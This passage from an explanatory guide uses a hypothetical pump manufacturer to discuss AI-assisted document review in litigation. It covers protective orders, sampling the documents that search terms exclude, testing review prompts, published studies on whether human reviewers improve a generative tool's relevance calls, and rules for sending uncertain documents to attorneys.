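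Other orders require less paperwork. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) describes an agreed Connecticut order that requires neither notice nor certification. It allows secure e-discovery platforms that only the attorneys on the case can open, and enterprise AI tools that neither train on the data nor retain it. A vendor that promises not to train on the data may still keep a copy, so the attorney has to check both. In the Colorado ruling that National Law Review covers, the judge refused to make parties get the opponent's consent and amend the order for every new tool, because competent counsel can apply the criteria themselves. AI terms may also appear outside the protective order. eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026) reports that a California judge declined to add them to the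 model order because his standing order already had them.

### Cutting the collection with search terms

Once the files are cleared, the attorneys decide how many of them the software will classify. Narrowing the set with search terms saves money, but the attorneys choose those terms when they know least about how the client's employees write. Kestrel's attorneys might search for "seal" near "leak", "fail" or "defect". A field engineer who writes "the gland is weeping again" is describing a leaking seal without using any of those words.

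No later step would find the engineer's message, because every later step works only on the 100,000 documents that the search terms kept. The usual check at the end of the review samples the null set, which contains none of the documents that the search terms removed. A better model wouldn't help either. Someone has to sample the removed documents to find out what the terms missed.

Suppose that 300,000 of the 500,000 documents Kestrel removed were duplicates or had the wrong dates, and the other 200,000 matched no search term. The attorneys read a random sample of 1,500 of those 200,000 and find that 45, or 3%, are responsive. This suggests that the search terms removed about 6,000 responsive documents, though with a sample of this size the true number is probably between 4,500 and 8,000. Reading the 1,500 documents takes 21 to 38 hours at the usual review speed.

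The 45 documents also show which words the attorneys missed. The attorneys can add "weeping", "gland" and an old part number to the search terms, run the search again and sample the documents that are still excluded. If they keep finding responsive documents with no common vocabulary, it may be better to drop the search terms and pay for the software to classify all 200,000.

Filters other than search terms need the same attention. Kestrel's date filter dropped every file from outside the five years in the city's request, including a 2024 email about a failure in 2022. Whoever set the filter took the request's dates to refer to the documents rather than the failures, probably without noticing that this was a legal question. File-type filters can also exclude relevant files. *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 study of generative AI review by Omrani, Yang and colleagues, left out image files and other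 documents unsuited to language-based analysis. That was reasonable in an experiment, but Kestrel's photographs of failed seals may be among its most important evidence, so a person has to look at them.

The other side may also want a say in this. In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation in New Jersey, which Ahmadia and colleagues cite, both sides accepted that the TAR model needed validation but disagreed about which set of documents the validation should cover.

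### Turning the request into a prompt

The attorneys set out what counts as responsive in a review protocol, a written set of instructions with background on the case. Omrani and colleagues describe protocols of anywhere from a few pages to dozens, which senior attorneys put substantial effort into writing. Kestrel's attorneys have a request of one sentence to start from, and they need to break it into questions that a reader can answer from the document alone:

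- Which part does the request cover? The seal may have two part numbers and a nickname, and Kestrel may use it in other pumps.
- What is a failure? A leak in the field clearly counts, but a leak in a laboratory test or a noisy shaft may not.
- Do the dates refer to the document or to the failure?
- How much does a document have to say about the seal? A warranty spreadsheet may have one relevant row in 3,000.

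An attorney should answer these questions, because each answer interprets the city's request in a way Kestrel may have to defend. It is best to settle them before anyone sets the filters, or at least to revisit the filters afterward.

Next, the attorneys need to find the cases the draft doesn't settle. They can search for documents that nearly fit, such as complaints about vibration, and have two people rule on 50 of them separately. Where the two disagree, the subject-matter expert decides and writes down the reason. A person or a program has to be able to apply the ruling using only the document, as with "Noise complaints are responsive if the writer connects the noise with the shaft or the seal." A rule such as "Noise complaints are responsive if the pump later leaked" wouldn't work, because a reader can't tell from a complaint what happened to the pump later.

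This matters even more for software. In the prototype that Omrani and colleagues built, the language model received one document at a time, each with the same prompt, and could not look up a pump's repair history in another file. The prompt contained the parts of the protocol that described responsiveness, the people and terms involved, and the issues in the case. It left out the instructions on privilege and redaction because surplus material that human reviewers can ignore would probably make the model's answers worse.

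The prompt then had the model pick out passages suggesting the document was responsive, explain the reasons for and against, and give a score. A score of 1 meant not responsive, 2 borderline, 3 responsive and 4 very responsive, while 0 meant too little information. For the test, Omrani and colleagues counted scores of 2 and above as responsive and put the zeros with the nonresponsive documents. An attorney should make both choices in a real case. A badly scanned service report might well score 0, and Kestrel would do better to send it to a reviewer than to leave it in the null set.

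### What the 2024 study found

The prototype ran on the language model GPT-4 during a live US lawsuit, with a test collection of 133,638 documents. With no tuning to the case, it found an estimated 96% of the responsive documents (recall), and an estimated 60% of the documents it selected were responsive (precision). The software had one disadvantage compared with the human reviewers, because its prompt used only the first version of the protocol, while the reviewers learned about the case as they worked.

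The answers used to grade GPT-4 may have favored it, though. Senior attorneys decided the correct coding while looking at both the human reviewers' decisions and GPT-4's output, so a persuasive explanation from GPT-4 could have swayed them on a close call. Seven of the eleven authors worked at Relativity, which was developing a product from the prototype, and the other four worked at Redgrave Data.

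These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since much newer models have replaced GPT-4. The prototype also turned the protocol into a prompt only once, whereas in the commercial workflow that Ahmadia and colleagues describe, people test and revise the prompt first. Relativity's later tool had lower recall (89%) and higher precision (85%) in the test by Keeling and colleagues, but that test involved a different case and different reviewers, so we can't tell from the two results how much the newer models or the added testing helped.

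### Testing the prompt

Prompt testing follows the pattern of TAR 1. Ahmadia and colleagues cite the *TAR 1 Reference Model* by Tara Emory, Jeremy Pickens and Wilzette Louis for this comparison, which presents TAR 1 as an established framework. However, the control set is harder to keep separate when testing a prompt. TAR 1 software never trains on it, but an attorney who has read it can unintentionally use details from it in the prompt.

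It helps to use one sample to improve the prompt and a separate one for the final test. An attorney codes the first sample, perhaps 300 documents, without seeing how the software coded them. The team then compares the attorney's coding with the software's and works out why each disagreement arose.

When the software and the attorney code a sample document differently, the prompt may be at fault. For example, laboratory failures may count under the protocol while the prompt mentions only customers, so someone rewrites the prompt. In other cases the protocol is incomplete because it doesn't cover, say, pumps that vibrate without leaking. The subject-matter expert then decides how to code them, and the team updates the protocol, the prompt and any affected coding in the sample. Sometimes the attorney made the mistake, such as missing a paragraph about the seal on page nine. The team then corrects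 the coding and leaves the prompt alone, since rewriting it to match a human mistake would make it worse. If the prompt is clear and the software still gets a type of document wrong after a rewrite or two, people should review that type instead.

If the team rechecks only the documents on which the attorney and the software disagree, every correction to the attorney's coding moves it toward the software's answer, and documents that both got wrong stay wrong. Someone should therefore also recheck a random sample of the documents on which the two agreed, ideally without knowing whether they agreed on any given document.

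After attorneys revise the prompt a few times using the same sample, the sample is no longer a fair test. For example, a larger sample of 1,000 documents might contain 100 responsive ones, of which the software finds 80. The attorneys read the 20 it missed. Ten are noise complaints, which the prompt doesn't mention, and the other 10 have nothing in common. The attorneys add a sentence about noise, which catches the first 10. They then add a phrase for each of the others, such as an engineer's nickname for a test rig, which catches 8 more. When they run the new prompt on the same 1,000 documents, the software finds 98 of the 100.

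A fresh sample of the same size would also contain about 10 noise complaints, and the new sentence would catch those. It would also contain about 10 odd documents, but they would be different ones, so the nickname of that test rig wouldn't help find them. Recall on the fresh sample would be about 90%. Kestrel has 10,000 responsive documents, so an attorney who trusted the 98% would expect to miss 200 but would miss about 1,000.

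The score can rise even if nobody reads the missed documents. Suppose the team tries ten prompts that all have a true recall of 80% but tend to miss different documents. On a sample with 100 responsive documents, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 86% on average by luck, and the team will choose that one.

For the final test, the team stops changing the prompt, draws a new random sample and has qualified reviewers code it blind, preferably people who didn't write the prompt. It should decide beforehand what result would be good enough. If the sample has 100 responsive documents and the software finds 90, estimated recall is 90%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points.

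If the prompt fails the final test, the team can use the test sample to improve it, but the next final test needs a new sample because the team has already used the old one to revise the prompt. The same applies to a control set used to score every revision. Coding 1,000 documents takes 14 to 25 hours, so there is good reason not to start the final test early.

### When to reopen the standard

The standard will probably need to change. Omrani and colleagues note that new documents often keep arriving for months or years during a review, and that in their case both the reviewers and the senior attorneys learned a great deal as they worked. Without rules for reopening the standard, reviewers tend to adjust it privately, and the same kind of document is treated differently in March and in June. The team should agree in advance which events require the subject-matter expert to revisit the standard.

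Attorneys should always revisit these decisions after an amended complaint or a new request. If the city adds a claim that the pump's bearings were also defective, the attorneys have to start with the search terms. The original terms were about seals, so they excluded most of the documents about bearings, and a new prompt can't classify documents that aren't in the tool. After changing the search terms, the team has to revise the protocol and then the prompt, and run the final test again.

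A new type of document is another reason to test again, because the test result applies only to the kinds of documents in the sample. If Kestrel adds chat messages from its service team, or reports in Portuguese from a distributor in Brazil, nobody knows how well the prompt works on them. A workable rule is not to rely on the software's calls on a new type until an attorney has coded a sample of that type without seeing those calls and then compared the two.

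Repeated overturns on one issue are harder to judge, because a few will happen by chance. Suppose that, based on the final test, attorneys are expected to overturn about 3% of the software's calls on warranty claims. In a batch of 50 such calls, they should expect one or two overturns. Five or more would occur in only about one in 60 batches, so five is a reasonable point at which to stop and investigate. Checking many issues and batches will produce some false alarms, but each takes only a short conversation to resolve.

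The expert then sorts the overturns the same way as the disagreements in the test, since the reviewers may be the ones who have drifted from the protocol. If the standard changes, the team records the date and the new wording, then applies the new standard to the documents already reviewed and those still to come, including any that Kestrel has already sent to the city or decided not to send.

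## Whether a human second look improves relevance calls

Once the prompt has passed its final test, the software classifies the whole collection. Kestrel then has to choose between filtered review, in which people confirm the 12,000 documents the software selects, and unfiltered review, in which they don't. The evidence is mixed on whether having people read the documents makes the production more accurate. The most useful data comes from a study designed to compare two products, and the effect of the human readers became clear only when other researchers reanalyzed that data.

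### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP released *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper by Robert Keeling and three colleagues. They had the same 45,004 documents reviewed in two ways. The documents came from the drug maker Mallinckrodt and are now public in the Opioid Industry Documents Archive. The archive's *Mallinckrodt Litigation Documents* lists records that include emails between sales representatives and physicians, sales training materials and advertisements.

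The standard for responsiveness was hard to apply. According to Keeling's *Results Are In*, a document was responsive only if it contained evidence of complying with, violating, or recklessly disregarding federal requirements. A document that merely discussed opioid sales didn't count.

The first review used Relativity's active learning tool with a team of 24 contract reviewers. They coded 34,409 documents in the order the software ranked them, and the production consisted of those they marked responsive. They later coded the other 10,595 as well, so every document had a human call. In the second review, a lawyer wrote prompts for aiR for Review, Relativity's generative tool, and its calls stood without anyone reading the documents. Relativity's *aiR for Review* explains that the tool's language model does not learn from one document to the next.

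A subject-matter expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the software's output and marked 73 of them responsive. His calls were the standard for judging both reviews. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Active learning with reviewers | Generative tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) |
| Precision | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) |
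| Elusion | 3% | 1% |
| Human time | 1,123 hours | 18 hours |

The first process found 47 of the expert's 73 documents, and the second found 64. The second also selected more documents overall, about 224 of the 1,000 compared with about 120. The recall intervals don't overlap, so chance in drawing the sample is unlikely to explain the gap in recall.

Relativity sells both tools, distributes the working paper, and published Keeling's account on its blog. Its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the paper independent. Cimplifi, a review company, supplied the reviewers and hosted the data. It reports in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers didn't know they were in a study. None of these three accounts identifies who paid for the study.

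### The same comparison with and without reviewers

The two headline recall figures measure different tasks, as Cormack and Grossman (2026) pointed out in October in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. A person could reject any document the software selected in the active learning review, but not in the generative review. Cormack and Grossman obtained the data from Redgrave and calculated recall for both tools with and without this human check.

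| Recall against the expert | Unfiltered | Filtered by the contract reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 97.2% | 64.4% |
| Generative tool | 87.7% | 59.5% |

The generative tool's advantage disappears in both columns. What makes the large difference is the human confirmation step, which lowers recall by 33 percentage points for one tool and 28 for the other. (The 59.5% is approximate. It doesn't correspond to a whole number of the expert's 73 documents, and the paper doesn't explain how Cormack and Grossman calculated it.)

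The 97.2% recall is less impressive because active learning had selected 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, and a random 76% would have had a recall of about 76%. Only 7.3% of the sample was responsive, so producing all 34,409 would have meant a precision of about 9%. Cormack and Grossman say that using active learning this way would probably be disproportionate. A fairer comparison is between tools that select similar numbers of documents, and Cormack and Grossman found that those differences were within the sampling error.

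They also tested their own program, Scalable Continuous Active Learning (S-CAL), which learns from a fixed sample of human coding. They trained it on the contract reviewers' calls on 2,000 documents, none from the expert's sample, and it roughly matched the generative tool. Coding that many documents takes 29 to 50 hours at the usual review speed.

Cormack and Grossman have an interest here too. The author note in Grossman and Cormack (2021) credits them with inventing continuous active learning, whose name is a registered trademark. Grossman also runs an e-discovery law and consulting firm. The note lists a Canadian government research council among her funders, and the 2026 paper names no funder. But their argument about filtering doesn't depend on their own software, because it uses only the calls that Redgrave's reviewers, expert and tools had already made.

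Both analyses also cover only one case, one review team and one set of prompts, which Redgrave keeps confidential. The 45,004 documents are a nonrandom part of a collection of 1.4 million. Cormack and Grossman add that the opioid litigation has had extensive press coverage. The web text used to train a language model may therefore contain more about that litigation than about Kestrel's pump seals.

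### What the reviewers removed

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how human confirmation would have changed the generative tool's selection. The tool selected 224 sample documents, of which the expert considered 64 responsive and 160 not. A filtered recall of 59.5% means that the reviewers would have kept about 43 of the 64 and rejected about 21.

The reviewers would also have rejected at least 84 of the 160 nonresponsive documents. The disagreement rates that Cormack and Grossman report imply that the reviewers marked about 124 of the 1,000 sample documents responsive and that the expert disagreed with 76 of those, so at most 76 nonresponsive documents could have passed the check.

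Measured against the expert's judgments, confirmation makes the calls more accurate overall, reducing the number of wrong calls from 169 to at most about 106. But it loses one responsive document for every four to eight unwanted ones it removes, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is.

The three e-discovery specialists in the study by Oard and colleagues priced review errors differently, which affects whether confirmation is worthwhile. Specialist 2 priced a missed responsive document at about 270 times an extra nonresponsive one, and Specialist 3 at ten times. At either set of prices, confirmation would do more harm than good even if the reading were free. Specialist 1's ratio was only three to one, so confirmation would save money before the cost of reading, but perhaps not enough to cover it.

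By the expert's standard, Redgrave's reviewers were also much worse than those in the invented Kestrel example. Kestrel's reviewers wrongly changed 5% of the software's correct calls, whereas Redgrave's would have wrongly changed about 32% of the correct calls among the selected documents. That raises the break-even error rate from 6.7% to between 24% and 38%, depending on how many of the 160 nonresponsive documents they would have removed. Redgrave's tool was wrong on 71% of the documents it selected, well above that range. Kestrel's is wrong on 33%, which falls within the range, so we can't tell whether reviewers like Redgrave's would leave Kestrel with fewer errors or more.

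Human confirmation also changes the comparison of hours. If the tool selected 22.4% of the whole collection, people would have about 10,000 documents to read. That would take roughly 140 to 250 hours, still a small fraction of 1,123 hours. Keeling says the tool's lower precision means that "more documents would be routed for potential human review." If people did review them, the workflow would take more than 18 hours, and its recall could be well below 88%.

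Kestrel might still want the filter for reasons that an error count doesn't include. The expert would consider about 7,200 of those 10,000 documents nonresponsive. Few companies would be comfortable giving an opponent thousands of internal documents it had no claim to, some of which might concern other products or customers.

### Disagreement between reviewers

So far "wrong" has meant "different from the expert," and reviewers differ from each other a great deal. Researchers usually measure agreement between two reviewers with the Jaccard index, also called overlap, which is the number of documents both marked responsive divided by the number at least one marked responsive.

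Suppose two of Kestrel's attorneys read the same 100 documents. The first marks 10 responsive, the second marks 12, and 6 documents are on both lists. The two lists contain 16 different documents, so their overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, is 6 ÷ 16, or 0.375. The attorneys make the same call on 90 of the 100 documents, but 84 of those are documents that neither marked responsive. The Jaccard index leaves these out because in most collections they would hide the disagreement.

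An attorney's recall and precision depend on whose calls we use as the answer key. If we treat the first attorney's calls as correct, the second has a recall of 60% and a precision of 50%. The figures swap if we treat the second's calls as correct, giving the first a recall of 50% and a precision of 60%, even though neither attorney's coding has changed.

The Redgrave data can also be scored using either side's coding as the standard. The contract reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered responsive, so their recall against his coding was 66%. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers considered responsive, so his recall against their coding would be 39%.

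Cormack and Grossman set the overlaps in the Redgrave study beside values from earlier research.

| Who coded the same documents | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Redgrave's expert and the contract reviewers | 0.322 |
| Redgrave's expert and S-CAL | 0.361 |
| Redgrave's expert and the generative tool, marginal documents included | 0.275 |
| Redgrave's expert and the generative tool, marginal documents excluded | 0.421 |
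| Retired analysts: a primary reviewer and each of two others | 0.295 and 0.350 |
| A review for the US Department of Justice: the original coding and each of two later teams | 0.163 and 0.158 |
| One state archivist at two different times, on three questions | 0.602 to 0.806 |

Redgrave's reviewers and expert agreed with each other about as well as professional reviewers usually do. Even the archivist's own two sets of calls differed noticeably. So the review's recall of 64% doesn't show that the team was unusually careless.

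It doesn't show that active learning failed to find the documents, either. Suppose the software had served up every document the expert wanted. The reviewers would still have rejected 34% of them, so recall couldn't have gone above 66%. The 64.4% was almost at this ceiling. (The team's own quality check failed to reveal the loss, because it looked only at the documents the reviewers had never opened.)

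The generative tool reached 88% recall only when Redgrave counted its marginal documents as responsive. In this table, the tool agreed with the expert less than the contract reviewers did with those documents included, but it had the highest agreement in the study without them. A stricter cut-off is therefore an alternative to human confirmation when the problem is too many nonresponsive documents. It requires no reading, but it would also lower recall.

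The expert's calls were an uncertain standard, since he later changed 10 of them to responsive after seeing the tool's reasons. Cameron observes in *Gen AI TAR*, an analysis for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, that the study had no second expert to settle whether the first was right. Without one, we can't tell whether a reviewer overlooked a paragraph or read it and reasonably reached a different conclusion.

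The disagreement can still do harm, because the attorney who signs Kestrel's response will assume that the production follows the expert's standard. If the reviewers read relevance more narrowly, Kestrel withholds documents that its own expert thinks it should produce. The lost recall shows that the reviewers weren't applying the expert's standard, though it doesn't prove that a third of the calls were wrong.

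S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly more than the reviewers who trained it did. One likely reason is that the reviewers' occasional mistakes have no pattern for the software to learn. The difference is small for a sample of this size, but Cormack and Grossman report that it is consistent with earlier results. If the difference holds up, using contract reviewers to train the software may work better than having them confirm its selections.

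### The older comparisons

Doubts about human review go back at least to 2010, when Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot published an article comparing computer classification with manual review. The Department of Justice figures in the table come from that article. When two new teams coded documents from an earlier review, their overlap with the original coding was only about 0.16.

In 2011, Grossman and Cormack argued that technology-assisted review could be more effective and more efficient than reading every document, using results from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference, a research program in which teams test search methods on shared collections. On 569,034 emails, the technology-assisted reviews ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision. Ahmadia and colleagues cite the same article as finding that human assessors missed 20% to 75% of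 the relevant documents. In 2012, a federal court approved computer-assisted review for the first time, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, relying on empirical studies.

These articles evaluated tools from 2009, which nobody is choosing between today. They also compared software with people reading everything, whereas Kestrel is deciding whether to have people check a selection the software has already made.

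### Where the errors were in a real matter

The 1,600-document study by Keeling and colleagues gives a better idea of which selections people should check. It tested the same Relativity tool on files from a closed case involving a regulator's subpoena. The figures of 89% recall and 85% precision come from a prepublication excerpt. The final article, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), reports 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision, which match its counts.

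The team excluded about 6% of the documents because they had no text, too little or too much. It revised the prompt using two sets of 50 documents, then ran it on the 1,600. Two attorneys who had led the original review divided the 1,600 between them and recoded them all, and their calls became the answer key. They were told not to defer to the tool or to the earlier coding, which is weaker protection than hiding both. Because only one of them recoded each document, the study can't show how often they would have disagreed.

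The tool sorted the documents into more than two groups, and the errors were spread very unevenly among them. The table counts borderline documents as not responsive, as the 83.9% figure does. It also counts documents the tool called junk or failed to process as not responsive.

| Tool's verdict | Documents | Wrong calls | Share wrong | Documents read per wrong call found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 85 | 15% | 6.5 |
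| Borderline | 368 | 69 | 19% | 5.3 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 60 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 | 3.2% | 31 |
| Failed to process | 16 | 9 | 56% | 1.8 |

The tool missed 90 responsive documents, 78 of which were in the borderline and failed groups. Those groups contain 384 documents, less than a quarter of the total. If people had read only those 384 and judged them all correctly, recall would have risen to 98%, with precision of about 87%. Counting every borderline document as responsive without reading it would have raised recall to 96.2% but lowered precision to 58.4%. In this study, human review would have been most useful for the borderline and failed documents.

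The 85 nonresponsive documents among the 554 marked relevant are harder to find. The tool gave all 554 the same score, so a reviewer couldn't have used the scores to pick out the doubtful ones.

The tool's precision is also partly due to the sample, in which 35% of the documents were responsive. If the tool made errors at the same rates on Kestrel's collection, where 10% are responsive, its precision would be about 53%. The article says the tool found responsive documents about as well as the original reviewers did and with fewer false alarms, but it gives no recall or precision for those reviewers.

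Results were weaker when the tool assigned documents to ten issues in the case. It disagreed with the original reviewers about at least one issue on 380 documents. The two lead attorneys sided entirely with the tool on 167 of these and entirely with the reviewers on 126, and they split the remaining 87. People were therefore no safer than software on issue tags overall, but the tool's failures had identifiable causes:

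- One issue covered only documents from 2023. The tool couldn't see the date field, so it found all 17 correct documents but also tagged 76 wrong ones.
- Another issue turned mostly on spreadsheets and charts, whose meaning was clearer on screen than in the extracted text. The tool tagged 23 documents and the reviewers tagged 57, with only 13 in common.
- The tool did so badly on a specialized type of internal workpaper that the team stopped the test early. It read each file without its cover page, couldn't follow links to supporting documents, and couldn't tell whether anyone had ticked a box.

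An attorney helps most when the answer isn't in the text the software reads, but these cases don't always need a second reader. A date filter would have fixed the first problem for all the documents at once, as the article suggests, and joining each workpaper to its cover page might have helped with the third.

Redgrave's lawyers ran this study with a client and an e-discovery vendor. The article doesn't identify the client, the vendor, or who paid for the study. The lawyers understood that the tool used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a current model may do better on all of these measures.

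### When a second look is worth having

Before Kestrel asks reviewers to confirm the software's selections, it should run a pilot on 300 randomly chosen documents from that set to check whether the reviewers read the request as its expert does. About 200 of the 300 should be responsive, which is enough to distinguish reviewers who reject 5% of the expert's responsive documents from reviewers who reject 30%. If the rate is near 30%, the attorneys should find out which documents the reviewers and the expert disagree about and clarify the protocol. Without that clarification, the reviewers will remove thousands of documents that the expert wants to produce.

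Having a person confirm the tool's selections is more useful when a large share of them are wrong, as tends to happen when responsive documents are rare. Redgrave's lawyers suggested that precision in their June study would have been higher in a richer collection, and Cormack and Grossman replied that, by the same reasoning, it would be lower in the full archive. Both points hold if the tool's error rates stay the same. Its precision of 28.6% would then rise to 56% in a collection that was 20% responsive and fall to 5% in one that was 1% responsive.

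Error rates vary between collections, though. In the 2009 tests, technology-assisted reviews achieved at least 67% precision even though no more than 1.5% of the emails were responsive to any request. Kestrel should therefore measure precision on its own documents before paying anyone to improve it.

Having people confirm the software's relevance calls may be worthwhile if an extra document in the production would reveal a trade secret, even if they wrongly exclude some responsive documents. For routine maintenance logs, Kestrel may do better to produce a few too many. It can also split the selection, for example by having people confirm the research department's files and accepting the software's calls on the logs.

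A second look also works better on questions whose answers the reader can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) looked at cases in which a court can rule against a defendant who never responded. People checked the cases against seven requirements, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. With an AI assistant, their precision rose or held steady on all seven, and their recall did so on six. They sometimes relied on the assistant too much but still caught most of its mistakes. The comparison was with people working alone, so it shows the benefit of adding AI to human review but doesn't test whether human review improves on AI alone.

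Some of Kestrel's questions are of this kind, such as whether a part number on an invoice belongs to the seal. The question of whether a vague complaint about noise concerns a seal failure is more like the one in the Redgrave study, and the expert, rather than another reviewer, needs to decide it.

The documents the software failed to process or called borderline are the best place to start. In the 1,600-document study, about one in five of these was a missed responsive document, compared with one in 60 of those the tool had confidently rejected. The study covered only one tool and one client's files, so the proportions may be different at Kestrel. A sample from each group will show whether they are.

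Human review is also becoming more expensive relative to AI review. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both put generative AI review in a lower per-document price band than review by on-site attorneys. As models improve, the same spending on human review will also yield fewer corrections. A team that found human confirmation worthwhile in its last case should therefore measure again before assuming it will be worthwhile in the next.

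## Rules for sending single documents to an attorney

An escalation rule states in advance which documents go to someone more senior or more expert, such as any document on which ten runs of the model disagree. Borderline and failed documents are obvious candidates for attorney review, but they are only some of the documents that software gets wrong.

### Four kinds of trigger

A fixed rule depends on a feature that a program can detect reliably, such as a lawyer's name, Portuguese text or a file with no readable text. It costs little, and anyone can check whether the program applied it. *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021) describes the common screen for privilege, which uses terms such as "Attorney" and "Counsel" to select documents for counsel to read. At Kestrel, the pump manufacturer, that screen would miss a document in which a manager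 passes on a lawyer's advice without naming the lawyer, and it would select lunch invitations copied to the in-house lawyer.

The second kind of trigger is low confidence. Some tools include doubt in their ratings. The tool in Everlaw's *Am Law 100 Firm Slashed Doc Review Time by Two-Thirds With GenAI* sorts documents into Yes, Soft Yes, Soft No and No, so a team can send the two soft groups to an attorney. But a score may measure something other than confidence. Relativity (2026) describes the 0-to-4 score in its aiR tool as a measure of relevance, so a 4 means that a document is very relevant, not that the rating is almost certainly right. Only the borderline score indicates doubt. Cormack and Grossman found only two workable cut-offs in that tool, a liberal one and a strict one. Kestrel couldn't use the score to pick out, say, the most doubtful 5% of its documents.

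A team can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of content moderation, notes that earlier research consistently found such numbers unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In its own tests, asking the model to reason step by step made it more confident but did not make its stated confidence more accurate.

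Under the third kind of rule, the team runs the same model several times on a document, or runs two different models, and sends the document to an attorney if the answers disagree. Repeating the same model is useful only if the software allows some random variation between runs. Even then, if a model gives the minority answer 10% of the time, ten runs will all give the same answer about 35% of the time.

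The fourth kind is novelty, meaning a document is unlike those the team used to test the software. A program can group documents by wording and flag any group in which no attorney has coded a document. It can also flag a sender's domain the first time it appears. These checks catch new kinds of document, but many will be newsletters and parking notices. They miss an email with familiar wording that has become important because of something a witness recently said.

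These triggers pick out different documents. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) tested two signals on a similar task, choosing medical papers for research reviews. How often the language model hedged didn't correlate with how often a separate program rated papers "maybe". An average of 22% of the papers went back to the same model with extra information because of hedging, and the model changed none of its decisions. If the same holds for legal documents, a second review by the same model is a poor substitute for review by a person.

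### Errors without any sign of doubt

All four triggers can miss a confident error, a wrong call that the software makes with no sign of doubt. Suppose Kestrel's prompt doesn't mention noise, and a customer writes, "The pump has become very loud, please send someone." The model may label this email not responsive ten times out of ten. A second model with the same prompt may give the same answer. The email is in English, it mentions no lawyer, and Kestrel receives hundreds like it.

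Errors can also have causes other than gaps in the prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that language models can give false answers with high certainty even when they are capable of answering correctly. Some of these errors recurred across different settings, and existing remedies did little to reduce them.

A second model helps only to the extent that the two models fail on different documents. Suppose each is wrong on 6,000 of Kestrel's 100,000 documents. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 360, and sending every disagreement to an attorney would reveal 5,640 of the first model's errors. If half of their errors were shared, it would reveal only 3,000. The models would agree on the other 3,000, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

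Models often make the same errors in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so disagreement between models may become a weaker warning of error as models improve.

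Confident errors also occur in real document review. In the 1,600-document study, sending every borderline and failed document to an attorney would have left 97 of the tool's 175 wrong calls uncorrected.

An attorney can estimate how many errors remain by coding a random sample of the documents that no rule escalated. Relativity suggests that quality control teams instead review documents with borderline scores or flagged doubts. That probably finds more errors per document read, but without random sampling a team would have no estimate of the errors in documents that had neither.

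### Deciding which calls to accept

Researchers call this division of labor selective classification. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a classifier, which gives an answer, and a selector, which determines whether that answer is used. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the software's answer stands. *Selective risk* is the average loss from error across those cases, or the error rate if every error counts the same.

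Suppose Kestrel's software classifies each of the 100,000 documents ten times. The answers are unanimous on 85,000 documents, of which 2,000 are wrong, and split on 15,000, of which 4,000 are wrong. If attorneys review the 15,000 documents with split answers, coverage is 85% and selective risk falls from 6% to 2.4%, but the 2,000 errors among the unanimous answers remain.

Sending more documents to an attorney lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv in which software labeled only 60% of a set of photographs. For 2% of the photographs it labeled, its five best guesses did not include the correct label.

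To rank the split documents, a program can calculate the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they divide. If a share *p* of the runs answers "privileged" and the rest "not privileged", then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For ten runs that split 7 to 3, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or 0.88 bits. Some programs use natural logarithms, which makes every value about 31% smaller.

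| Split of ten answers | Entropy in bits | With natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 5 to 5 | 1 | 0.69 |

Like a confidence score, entropy has to be tested against human coding, because a 7-to-3 split doesn't mean the majority answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. If an attorney codes 200 documents with that split and finds the majority answer wrong on 40, the error rate for that group is about 20%. Calibration means turning scores into probabilities that match actual error rates. A common measure of how well it worked is expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed rate, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

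### When the risk exceeds the cost of reading

With a calibrated probability, the team can apply the usual cost comparison to a single document. Let *p* be the chance that the software's call is wrong, *L* the cost of the error and *r* the cost of having an attorney read the document. If the attorney is always right, the comparison reduces to escalating when

p × L > r, or p > r ÷ L

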